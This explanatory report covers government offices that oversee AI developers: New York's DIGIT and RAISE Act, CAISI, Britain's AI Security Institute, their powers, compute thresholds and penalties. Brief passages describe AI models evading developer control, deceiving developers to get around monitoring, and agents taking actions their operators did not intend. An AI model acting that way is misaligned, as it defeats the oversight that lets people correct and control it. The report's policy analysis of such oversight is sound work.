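# Government offices that oversee AI developers: their design and mandates

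## What these offices are and whom they oversee

An AI oversight office is a government body, or a unit within one, that monitors, tests, advises on or regulates the companies that build AI models. Its mandate is the set of tasks, subjects and powers that a law or an executive order gives it. The first of these offices date from 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared and the year governments held a summit on AI safety in Britain. One of the newest is New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. Governor Kathy Hochul set out plans for it early in 2026 (National Law Review, *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda*, 2026). It made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). On 10 November it opened the portal through which the largest developers must register by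 1 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

Offices with similar names can hold very different powers, and an office with a long list of tasks can have no powers at all. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about policy documents, which is that voluntary guidance may explain a practice in more detail than a binding law does but carry no penalty for a company that ignores it. It helps to sort the offices by what they can demand from a developer, what they can decide, and what they can punish.

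### Five roles

An evaluator tests models, often for abilities that could help someone mount a cyberattack or build a weapon. That role alone gives it no right to demand anything from developers, so it relies on them to grant access voluntarily. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) works this way. In 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, in addition to its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. An evaluator decides what its tests show and whom to tell, but it cannot hold a model back or fine anyone.

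An office that receives reports can demand documents because a statute gives it that power. Frontier developers in New York, for instance, will have to tell DIGIT about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Such an office mostly decides how to handle the information, including which other agencies should see it. A company that fails to report breaks the law, but the power to punish it may belong to another body.

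Rule-makers decide what the legislature left open, such as the form of a filing or whether an additional one is needed, and their decisions bind companies without their consent. Enforcers can punish companies, a power that New York divides between the attorney general and DIGIT. The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. DIGIT can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day, after a hearing, on a large developer that fails to register.

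The fifth role is adviser or coordinator. An adviser writes recommendations, and a coordinator gets agencies to work on the same problem in compatible ways. Neither can compel a developer to do anything. An office whose only duty is to study how AI affects employment is an adviser, however large the subject.

Most offices do several of these five jobs, and which ones an office can do matters more than whether it is called a "regulator". Under New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that set out the state's present rules, DIGIT receives reports, makes rules and imposes small penalties. From 2028 it will also write a yearly report that can recommend changes to the law. The bill does not give it power to test models itself.

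### Whom New York's law covers

The definitions in New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) determine whom its office oversees, and they largely match California's. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two states define catastrophic risk in the same way. New York's definitions appear in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) and take effect on 1 January 2027.

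A foundation model is an AI model that a developer has trained on broad data, designed for general output, and made adaptable to many different tasks. It is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations in total, where an operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

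Suppose a developer spends 9×10^25 operations on the first run. That is under the line. It then spends another 2×10^25 on reinforcement learning, a stage in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. The sum is

9×10^25 + 2×10^25 = 11×10^25 = 1.1×10^26,

so the law covers the model, although neither stage alone would have brought it in. The later stage makes up about 18% of the total in this example, which is not an exotic figure. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, report industry estimates of 10 to 20% for training after the first run, with many observers expecting the share to rise. A rule that counted only the first run would miss more with each year. (The European Union's AI Act draws its line at 10^25. The same model would have crossed that one about a ninth of the way through its first run.)

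A frontier developer is a person or non-governmental organisation that has trained such a model, or has started training one and intends to use that much computing, so the duties can begin before the model is finished. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a laboratory with $50 million in sales counts as large if its parent company has $2 billion. The act exempts accredited New York universities doing academic research, and it applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

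Catastrophic risk is narrower than the everyday phrase. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the model must contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come from a single incident, in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
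- carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere, lawful activity by the federal government, and falls in the value of a company's shares. The single-incident test probably excludes more than any of these exceptions. It would rule out unfair hiring decisions spread over a million applicants, or wages that fall over a decade. The European Union's rules are broader, and CSIS lists large-scale manipulation, violations of rights and environmental harm among the risks and harms they cover.

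The act defines a critical safety incident separately, with a lower threshold in some places. Loss of control of a frontier model qualifies if it injures one person. A model that deceives its own developer to get around monitoring can qualify even if nobody is injured, as long as the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The clause on theft of a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves, covers only thefts that result in death or bodily injury. It excludes a theft that has not yet hurt anyone, which is odd in a system meant to give early warning.

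### Why regulate the developer as well as the user

Many harmful uses of AI are already illegal. A fraudster who uses a chatbot is still committing fraud, and a hospital that uses a diagnostic model still owes its patients a duty of care. People who favor regulating only the uses of AI argue that these laws are enough and that they leave developers free to experiment.

But some of the risk arises where there is no outside user. A model can cause harm inside the company that built it before any customer uses it, and an intruder can steal its weights. The developer also trained the model and ran the early tests. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, says that more capable models are likely to have dangerous abilities not yet seen in existing ones. A business that rents access to a model can hardly guard against an ability that its supplier has not found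 or has not disclosed.

New York's legislature gave a more modest reason for its law. It found that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers provide consistent and sufficient information. On this view, the law makes an existing practice mandatory and comparable across companies.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a modelling paper, warns that enforcing rules against individual application makers might miss the largest firms, which have the most influence over where the technology goes. *Ninety five theses on AI*, a 2024 list from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank generally wary of regulation, argued that rules based on "use" or "risk" often cover far more than rules about a specific technology, and cited the EU's act as an example. Ball and Ramakrishnan agree that rules on use can burden developers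 too, because compliance costs deter customers.

None of this justifies regulating developers alone. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British policy, proposes rules for frontier systems that complement the rules on particular uses. It also warns that strict British rules could deny people in Britain the benefits of the technology while doing little to reduce the risk worldwide. That objection is stronger for a country with few of the leading laboratories than for California.

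### The trouble with counting computation

A threshold based on computing is a proxy for how capable and dangerous a model is, which is harder to measure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), from a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom asked for advice, explains why such thresholds are attractive. Developers have fairly settled methods of measuring training computation and can estimate it before training begins. Outsiders who run the computing facilities may be able to check it. Test results come only after development, and evidence of a model's effect on the public comes even later. The delay matters because a developer cannot easily take precautions during training if it learns only after release that the law applied.

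The main objection is that training is no longer the only source of capability. A model can also do better by using more computing power when it answers a question, a stage engineers call inference. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which "thinks" before it answers and does better with more time. A smaller version, o1-mini, could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but it almost certainly would not have met the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed that month.

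Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that a capability that needs 10^26 training operations when the model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 if the model samples many answers or reasons at greater length. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but a hundredfold reduction would put a model far below both New York's and the EU's thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker's broader conclusion that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing".

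Even counting the computing is harder than the worked example suggests. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computing that generated artificial training data, or the part of a failed run that the developer had to repeat. New York's text covers later training but not these two cases. DIGIT could presumably settle both by rule. A developer just under the threshold would have good reason to prefer the narrower count. The threshold can also become too broad, because more models cross it as computing gets cheaper, including ones nowhere near the frontier.

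Defenders of thresholds reply that a crude measure is still useful if it serves only as a filter. The California Report rejects training computation as a sole test and concludes that, if lawmakers use it at all, it may work best as an easy first screen for developers who deserve a closer look. Ansari, who argues strongly for the inference objection, also keeps the threshold as a pre-screen. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published shortly after the 2024 veto, called thresholds the best available tool for limiting the burden of regulation. A small company far below the threshold can ignore the law, which it could not do under a vaguer test of "dangerous" models.

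This reply is reasonable, but its strength depends on what the filter triggers. If crossing the line means publishing a document and reporting accidents, wrongly including a model puts little burden on its developer, and missing a model that should be covered is the more serious worry. If crossing it meant waiting for permission to release, wrongly including a model would be a much greater burden, and a count of operations alone would be weak grounds for imposing it.

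Ball and Ramakrishnan would replace the model-based trigger with one based on the company, such as its annual spending on AI research or computing. The California Report raises concerns about ordinary company measures such as headcount, because small firms can build very influential models and a large firm in another industry may only be trying AI out. New York combines the two approaches. It uses computing to define frontier developers and revenue to determine which of them have heavier duties, so a small company with a very large model must still report incidents.

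Any fixed numerical threshold will become outdated, and jurisdictions differ in who may change it. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, notes that the European Commission can amend the EU threshold through a delegated act, while California's law requires only a yearly reassessment. New York's statute sets the threshold, and DIGIT can recommend a new one to the legislature. The Center would prefer that CAISI write a definition based on capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that this would be easy, because in 2025 researchers still disagreed about which properties of a model were dangerous and how to measure them.

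### The main offices

The table lists the main bodies in six jurisdictions. California gave the job to an existing agency, as the law firm Jones Walker points out, so its row shows the year the agency's AI duties began. The EU's AI Office shares enforcement of the AI Act with the rest of the Commission and with national authorities.

| Office | Year | Host body | Roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIGIT (New York) | 2026 | Department of Financial Services | Receiver of reports, rule-maker, enforcer, adviser |
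| AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit (New York) | 2026 | Attorney general's office | Enforcer, adviser |
| Office of Emergency Services (California) | 2026 | Governor's office | Receiver of reports |
| CAISI (United States) | 2023, as the AI Safety Institute | National Institute of Standards and Technology | Evaluator, adviser |
| AI Security Institute (United Kingdom) | 2023, as the AI Safety Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Evaluator, adviser |
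| AI Office (European Union) | 2024 | European Commission | Evaluator, receiver of reports, enforcer, coordinator |
| AI Safety Institute (India) | 2025 | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Evaluator, adviser |

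## Offices that test models but cannot give orders

The AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain and CAISI in the United States test frontier models, often before public release. Their findings depend on what companies agree to show them.

### Two institutes without a statute

The British government founded its institute in 2023, the year it hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Its policy until then had been to leave AI to existing regulators, who would deal with particular uses rather than the underlying technology. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, the arrival of ChatGPT raised doubts about whether that was enough. Ministers created the institute to monitor the risks, but unlike the EU, they did not regulate the development of frontier models.

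No act of Parliament sets out what AISI does, so ministers can change its job by announcement. In February 2025 they renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. A minister told Parliament that the team focused on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that its work did not centre on free speech or on deciding what counts as bias (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 24th February 2025*, 2025). By this account, the new name described what the team had always done. CSIS treats the change as part of a wider move away from the word "safety", which also disappeared from the titles of the international summits. Both accounts may be right, since a government can keep running the same tests while changing the reasons it gives for them.

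In July 2026 the prime minister broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed AISI, and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government. This brought its testers closer to the people who make policy. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) also announced an AI Taskforce, which works for the prime minister and leads the government's overall AI strategy.

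CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency within the US Department of Commerce. It was founded in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sets its tasks and has made it the industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing, joint research and good practice on commercial AI. Its mandate is flexible but not very secure, because a later secretary could just as easily assign it different tasks.

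### How a voluntary test works

A test begins with an agreement between the office and the developer. The American institute made its first two agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, a strategy from July 2025. The agreements cover research and the evaluation of models before and after release. The five companies do not include Meta or any Chinese developer.

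The developer then gives the office access to the model. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, companies frequently supply a version with reduced safeguards or none. Developers usually train a commercial model to refuse requests for help with, for example, a nerve agent. A tester who receives only refusals learns that the safeguard held on those attempts, but not what the model could do for someone who got around it. Removing the safeguard lets the tester measure that ability directly. The company is then handing over something more dangerous than the product it plans to sell, which it is unlikely to do for an office it distrusts.

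CAISI's tests concern national security. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. A company would find classified testing hard to reproduce, since most of its staff cannot see the secret material an official might use to check a model's answers about weapons.

AISI's work on cyberattacks gives an idea of what such testing can produce. Its researchers measured how long a cyber task could be before frontier models stopped completing it reliably. (In this kind of research, the length of a task normally means the time a skilled person would need for it.) Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament by the minister for AI, reported the result, which AISI had published in May. The length had doubled every five months since late 2024. If L₀ is the length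 at the start and t the number of months since, the trend is

L(t) = L₀ × 2^(t/5).

If the length of task that models can reliably manage doubles every five months, it grows about 5.3 times (2^2.4) in a year. If models could reliably manage a one-hour task in December 2024, the trend would put them at between ten and eleven hours (2^3.4) seventeen months later, in May 2026. Most of the newest models were substantially above the trend.

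These figures are a good reason to test every new model before release, because a year-old result would understate current ability about fivefold. They do not show how often an attack would succeed against a company with competent defenders, because the test tasks have known solutions and nobody is working to stop the model.

After testing, the office tells the developer what it found. NIST describes the results as "voluntary product improvements", so the developer decides whether and how to fix a weakness. The government keeps what it has learned about the model's abilities and how American models compare with foreign ones.

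The public may learn very little about the results of these tests. In May 2026 NIST said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. The announcement gave no scores and did not identify any model that a developer had changed as a result. The count shows that companies do provide access, which some sceptics of voluntary testing doubted, but not whether that access makes anyone safer. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon might help someone build one, but publishing a score or a date would seldom carry that risk.

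Testing has its own dangers. Narayan told Parliament that over the summer of 2026 AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had taken consequential actions their operators did not intend. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself had reported such incidents. In each case people had given the agent a task and left it to work for hours or days. An office that runs capable models without their usual safeguards therefore needs secure facilities, and the case for checking on the testers is stronger than it was when they mainly put questions to chatbots.

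### The voluntary framework of June 2026

The federal government can now get access to unreleased models through an executive order as well as through CAISI's agreements. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. CSIS reports that Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, then spoke of an executive order under which future models of this kind would reach the public only "after they've been proven safe". The order that President Trump signed on 2 June was milder. It provides for 30 days of government access before release, down from a reported 90 in a draft, according to TechTarget.

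The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave several departments 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and to design a voluntary framework together with developers. The process was to include a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides after consulting other officials.
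2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. A developer that plans to supply its partners on 31 March could give the government access on 1 March, or not until 29 March, because the order sets a maximum period but no minimum.

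Under New York's approach, a developer can add up its own training computation and know whether the law applies. The order's threshold instead depends on a model's abilities, which is closer to what people worry about, but the test is secret and the company has to ask for the result. The threshold covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was unremarkable at hacking but very good at designing pathogens could stay below it. The NSA makes the central judgment. The order gives the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, a consulting role and does not mention CAISI, so it leaves open how the new framework fits with the five agreements.

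The answer may be in the framework itself, but the administration has kept it private. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final, without disclosing the document, the metrics or a starting date. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare.

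Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, which implies that it is not really voluntary. The text of the order supports the opposite view, since it rules out reading its section on frontier models as authority for compulsory licensing or clearance. But that clause limits only its own section, and the government has other powers. Ten days after the signing, it used export controls to bar people who are not US citizens from two Anthropic models. A company deciding whether to volunteer access would surely remember that, so its choice is less free than the order's text suggests. Until the framework is public, outsiders cannot tell what happens to a developer that declines.

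Conner also asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, a question that matters a great deal to AISI. On 12 October the British government announced in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". This suggests, but does not prove, that British testers now need the US government's cooperation as well as the developer's.

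### Should the tester also be the regulator?

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that AISI should not become a regulator. It recommends making AISI an independent technical body, at arm's length from ministers, that would advance the science of evaluation, promote international standards for safety tools, and support outside assessments of developers. The move to the Cabinet Office instead made AISI less independent of ministers.

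One reason to keep testing separate from enforcement is that companies may be more open with an office that cannot punish them. A developer that shares a model without its safeguards, along with its engineers' private worries about it, could be handing over evidence against itself. If the office could impose a fine, the company's lawyers would probably want to send only what the law required. The other reason is that enforcement power may make the science worse. When a test result can block a product worth billions, the company has a strong motive to contest the method, and researchers may start choosing tests that are easy to defend over tests that are informative. A regulator that has acted on its own test results also has a stake in those results being right.

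These offices are weakest when a company refuses to cooperate. In 2024 the Commons science committee reported that the institute had been unable to get access to some developers' models for testing before release, although companies had publicly agreed to this at the Bletchley summit. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the committee wanted the next government to name the developers that had refused. Publicity was about the only sanction available. Companies had little to fear from an office that could not give them orders, but that was not enough to secure their cooperation. A regulator would not necessarily have learned more, since a company can obstruct a regulator too.

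Five large developers have signed up with CAISI, which looks like a better record. Three of them signed in May 2026, a few weeks after Mythos, when the White House was openly considering a compulsory review. They may have trusted CAISI because it could not punish them, or they may have hoped that a voluntary arrangement would prevent a stricter one. The signatures are therefore weak evidence that companies cooperate because the tester lacks power.

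A company can also cooperate at first and then refuse to wait for the tests to finish. For example, a developer might give an institute ten days with a model, and on the eighth the testers might find signs that it can help someone make a pathogen. They want three more weeks to be sure, but the developer has a launch date and a competitor, and its own safety team is satisfied. The institute can raise its concerns with the company, warn ministers and, if its agreement allows, tell the public that the tests were incomplete, but it cannot delay the launch. In Britain no other body has a clear power to do so either, and a parliamentary committee counts this among the gaps in the country's defences.

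The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. The committee calls AISI's work invaluable but warns that, as long as cooperation is voluntary, a company can keep a new model from the testers until launch, stay quiet about an incident, or carry on as planned when the testers dispute its view that a model is safe. The ten gaps it identifies include the lack of independent checks on safety claims, compulsory incident reporting, statutory powers to obtain models, and any power to restrict or halt deployment.

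People who want to close these gaps disagree about where the powers should go. ControlAI, a campaign group, would turn AISI into an independent regulator that sets and enforces safety standards for frontier models. This would keep decisions close to the expertise, and no second office would have to understand a finding before acting on it. It would also sacrifice whatever candour the present arrangement produces. *From Turing to Tomorrow* proposes a flexible regulator that applies broad principles to the most advanced AI development. Combined with the Tony Blair Institute's plan for AISI, this would give Britain a scientific body that tests models and a separate regulator that acts on the results.

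The separate regulator seems the better design, provided that the testers can insist on access. The argument about candour counts against letting testers punish companies, but much less against a law that requires companies to supply a model and leaves any penalty for refusal to another body. Britain's air accident investigators work in much this way. They can demand evidence, but their purpose is to prevent future accidents, and they do not apportion blame. Companies might still volunteer less than they do now about matters the law did not list. But the law would also bind developers that do not cooperate now, and those that already do would lose little.

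A split also has drawbacks. The regulator would need enough technical staff to understand the testers' findings, and the two would have to agree in advance on what kind of result calls for action. Otherwise the testers could report a danger and the regulator could spend a month deciding whether it was one. The committee thinks a government answerable to Parliament should decide what risks are acceptable, with scientists informing its decisions. The first gap it identifies is that Britain has not defined those risks.

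Keeping AISI away from enforcement does not make it accountable either. In July 2026 the same committee, under its earlier name, asked to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. The request "went unconfirmed" for almost two months, according to a letter to AISI's director from the Business and Trade Committee (2026), and the date AISI then offered fell in a parliamentary recess. The discourtesy may have been small, but a statute could have required AISI to report to Parliament.

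### What the British government has decided

The Labour government elected in 2024 had promised to regulate the development of the most powerful models. By December 2026 it had not done so, and ministers were giving conflicting indications of whether it would.

In October the government appeared to be moving towards legislation. The Cabinet Office announced that it would consider strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as hospitals and utilities, to deal with AI systems that escape human control. The government would also consider how to identify and report serious incidents and near misses. "We will legislate wherever necessary", Narayan said, and he told companies not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control. The government then tabled a new clause for the bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI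 firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical piece in the opinion magazine UnHerd, describes the clause as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

On 6 December, however, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He told the BBC that Britain might lose access to technology developed overseas if it regulated alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He also said that no single country could pass such a law, as Constantin reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026). In the week before the interview, the prime minister and MI6, the foreign intelligence service, had both warned about AI.

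The two positions are compatible, but only just. A government could want a discretionary power to inspect a company and still refuse to require every frontier model to pass a test before release. But Reynolds's objection applies to both, because a foreign developer that would withhold a model to avoid a compulsory test might also withhold it to avoid an inspection.

His worry has some basis. The committee itself observes that most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond the reach of British law. Britain is a smaller market than either, and a company could launch there last or not at all. Still, this is a prediction about how companies would behave, and its plausibility depends on what the law requires. A duty to give AISI a few weeks with a model while CAISI also has it would delay a developer very little, whereas a British veto over release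 would be a far greater burden. Illinois has already approved a bill that makes outside evaluation compulsory for frontier developers, so a single jurisdiction can pass such a rule, although Illinois has the advantage of being in the country where most of those developers are.

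## One new office or several existing agencies

New York and California require much the same documents from AI developers, but they made different kinds of body responsible for administering their rules. New York created a new office, DIGIT, inside its Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises banks and insurers. California divided the work among four existing bodies.

California and New York each began with a design close to the one the other eventually adopted. SB 1047, the California bill of 2024, would at first have created a single new regulator. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 directed incident reports to two existing bodies, the attorney general and the state's emergency services division. Governor Hochul signed that bill in December 2025, having already agreed changes with the legislature. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's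 *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. It repealed the first text entirely and put a new office in charge.

### What DIGIT can require

The act does not use the name DIGIT. The bill that Hochul signed, as published by the New York State Senate, provides for "an office" within DFS that carries out the act and reports to the superintendent, who heads DFS. It sets no minimum staff size and no qualifications or fixed term for the office's head. A later governor could let DIGIT shrink to a few people without the legislature's approval, although someone would still have to perform its duties.

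Registration is the office's strongest power over companies. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the section of the state code on registration, bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The requirement resembles licensing, except that a licensing authority can normally turn an applicant down, while the act gives DIGIT no grounds for refusing a company that files a complete statement and pays, however dangerous its model may be.

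The statement identifies the developer, every name it trades under, its principal place of business, its offices in the state and three people officials can contact. A private company also lists everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it or did so in the preceding five years, while a publicly traded company lists only those who own half or more.

Suppose a foreign investment fund holds 8% of a private developer. The fund goes on the list, and if it sells its stake, it stays on as a former owner for five years. If the developer instead goes public, the fund comes off the list at the next filing. Federal securities law already requires holders of more than 5% of a public company to report their stakes, which may be why New York requires less disclosure from public companies.

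A statement lasts two years at most. The developer must renew it sooner if the model changes owners or if the information in it changes materially. A company can become a large developer overnight, because the $500 million test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. One that first exceeds $500 million in 2027 needs a statement on 1 January 2028, probably before it has closed its books for the year. The act contains no grace period, but DIGIT could create one by rule or choose not to seek a penalty.

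The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. The act is less clear about whether the names of their owners are public. It exempts incident reports and risk summaries from New York's freedom of information law, but the exemption does not mention disclosure statements. A journalist could request the ownership lists in those statements, and the company would need a general exemption to keep them private.

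DFS recovers the direct and indirect costs of administering the act by charging large developers "pro rata shares". The act does not specify what the shares are proportional to, which could make a large difference to what each developer pays. If the costs were $5 million a year and five developers had registered, equal shares would be $1 million each. If four of them had revenue of $1 billion each and the fifth had $46 billion, shares proportional to revenue would be $100,000 for each of the four and $4.6 million for the fifth.

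### How far the rule-making power goes

Section 1429 authorises DIGIT to adopt regulations that implement the act. The office also "may consider" further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The examples in the New York State Assembly's printed text are information about what happens after a critical safety incident, sharing plans and protocols, and the delivery of safety frameworks to the office.

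The awkward phrase "may consider" most naturally means that DIGIT can impose a requirement once it has considered it, since an agency doesn't need a statute's permission just to consider one. A company facing an expensive new filing might still argue in court that DIGIT can only consider the requirement.

Even if the section is read generously, the extra requirements all concern information. The section does not mention ordering a test, setting a maximum level of risk or delaying a release. DIGIT also cannot change the computing or revenue thresholds.

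DIGIT can also let developers meet New York's incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard. It may designate, by regulation, a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard and satisfy New York by sending DIGIT copies of its federal reports. If it then fails to meet the federal standard, it violates the state act. DIGIT must withdraw the designation if the federal standard stops being equivalent. New York can therefore accommodate a future federal reporting system without passing another law.

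DIGIT's registration portal is already open. The EconoTimes report on the opening describes registration, incident reporting and fees but mentions no regulations. Registration can go ahead without regulations because the act lets the office prescribe the form of the statement. It is harder to use a form to settle the basis for the fees or the problems that Ball and Ramakrishnan raised about counting training computation.

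### What a late filing costs

New York's attorney general can sue a large developer on four grounds:

- it fails to publish or transmit a document that the act requires
- it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its safety framework
- it fails to report an incident
- it fails to follow its own framework.

DIGIT deals with the narrower matters of missing statements, false information in them and unpaid fees. Nobody else can sue under the act.

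Take a developer whose statement is due on 1 January 2027 and who files it on 30 June, 180 days late. After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can impose

180 × $1,000 = $180,000

plus an amount equal to any fees the developer has not paid. With $400,000 in unpaid fees, the total would be $580,000. The drafting leaves some doubt about whether that second amount is the debt itself or a penalty on top of the debt. If it is only the debt, a company that files on time but pays its fee a year late owes nothing extra.

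The attorney general may be able to add to this. A disclosure statement is arguably a document that the developer has to "transmit", and DIGIT's penalty comes on top of any other liability under the act. If a court agreed, the same late filing could cost up to another $1 million. With later violations capped at $3 million each, the most the attorney general could recover for n violations, in millions of dollars, is

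1 + 3(n − 1),

or $28 million for ten. The act does not explain how to count them, so a report that arrives a month late might be one violation or several.

These sums are small for the companies concerned. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the minimum to count as large, takes in about $1.37 million a day. DIGIT's daily penalty is less than a thousandth of that, and the $1 million maximum for a first violation equals about eighteen hours of revenue. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, it equals about ten minutes.

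Penalties of this size will probably work on a developer that forgets to file or files late, because filing is cheaper than arguing with the state. They are much weaker against a developer with a reason to stay silent. Suppose that reporting an incident would delay a launch and cost $20 million. Even if the company were certain to be caught, hiding the incident and paying a $1 million penalty would leave it $19 million better off. The attorney general would have to prove eight violations before the maximum penalty, $22 million, exceeded the company's gain. If the company thought it had only an even chance of being caught, the number would rise to fifteen.

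Other consequences probably deter developers more than financial penalties do. Customers can see when a well-known developer is missing from the published list, and a bank that DFS supervises may not want a supplier that is breaking a law DFS administers. A lawsuit could also reveal a company's internal messages in open court. These pressures would have little effect on a developer with little reputation to lose and few customers in New York.

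The act also has a gap in how it covers smaller developers. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents, but the attorney general's penalties apply only to large ones. DIGIT's penalties apply to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", which the act never defines. The drafters presumably meant a frontier model belonging to a large developer. If so, a smaller developer that conceals an incident breaks the law but faces no penalty under it. The act leaves other laws in force, so the attorney general might be able to bring a case under one of those.

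### The attorney general's new unit

New York Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET) on 17 November. The unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). It is part of her office's Economic Justice Division (James, *Here’s What My Office Did This Week*, 2026), where its leader, Cristy Phillips, was a special counsel. The unit was still hiring when EconoTimes reported the announcement, six weeks before the act takes effect.

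The RAISE Act will be only part of ASSET's work. The unit will also help enforce state laws that require chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts, restrict chatbot features that may harm children, and ban the distribution of harmful intimate images, including ones made with AI. It will advise investigators elsewhere in the office and draft policy proposals.

Staff who handle chatbot cases as well as catastrophic risk would get more practice than staff in a unit devoted to catastrophes, which are rare. Chatbot cases should teach them how to obtain documents from AI companies and interpret them. But these cases arrive all the time and have identifiable victims, so a small team might keep putting off problems that haven't harmed anyone yet, such as a missing paragraph in a safety framework.

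The attorney general can also get information without going through DIGIT. Spangler reported that the attorney general's office publicised a portal in September for technology workers to report dangerous and possibly illegal AI development. Jones Walker noted that an earlier text of the RAISE Act prohibited retaliation against employees who use the portal. The final act has no section protecting them, so they have to rely on whatever protection other laws give.

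### How California lost its single office

SB 1047 originally proposed a more ambitious office than DIGIT. The version that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 would have created a Frontier Model Division within California's Department of Technology. Developers would have sent the division yearly certifications of compliance and reports of safety incidents. The division would have reviewed the certifications, published summaries of its findings, issued guidance, advised the attorney general on possible violations, and charged developers fees to cover its costs.

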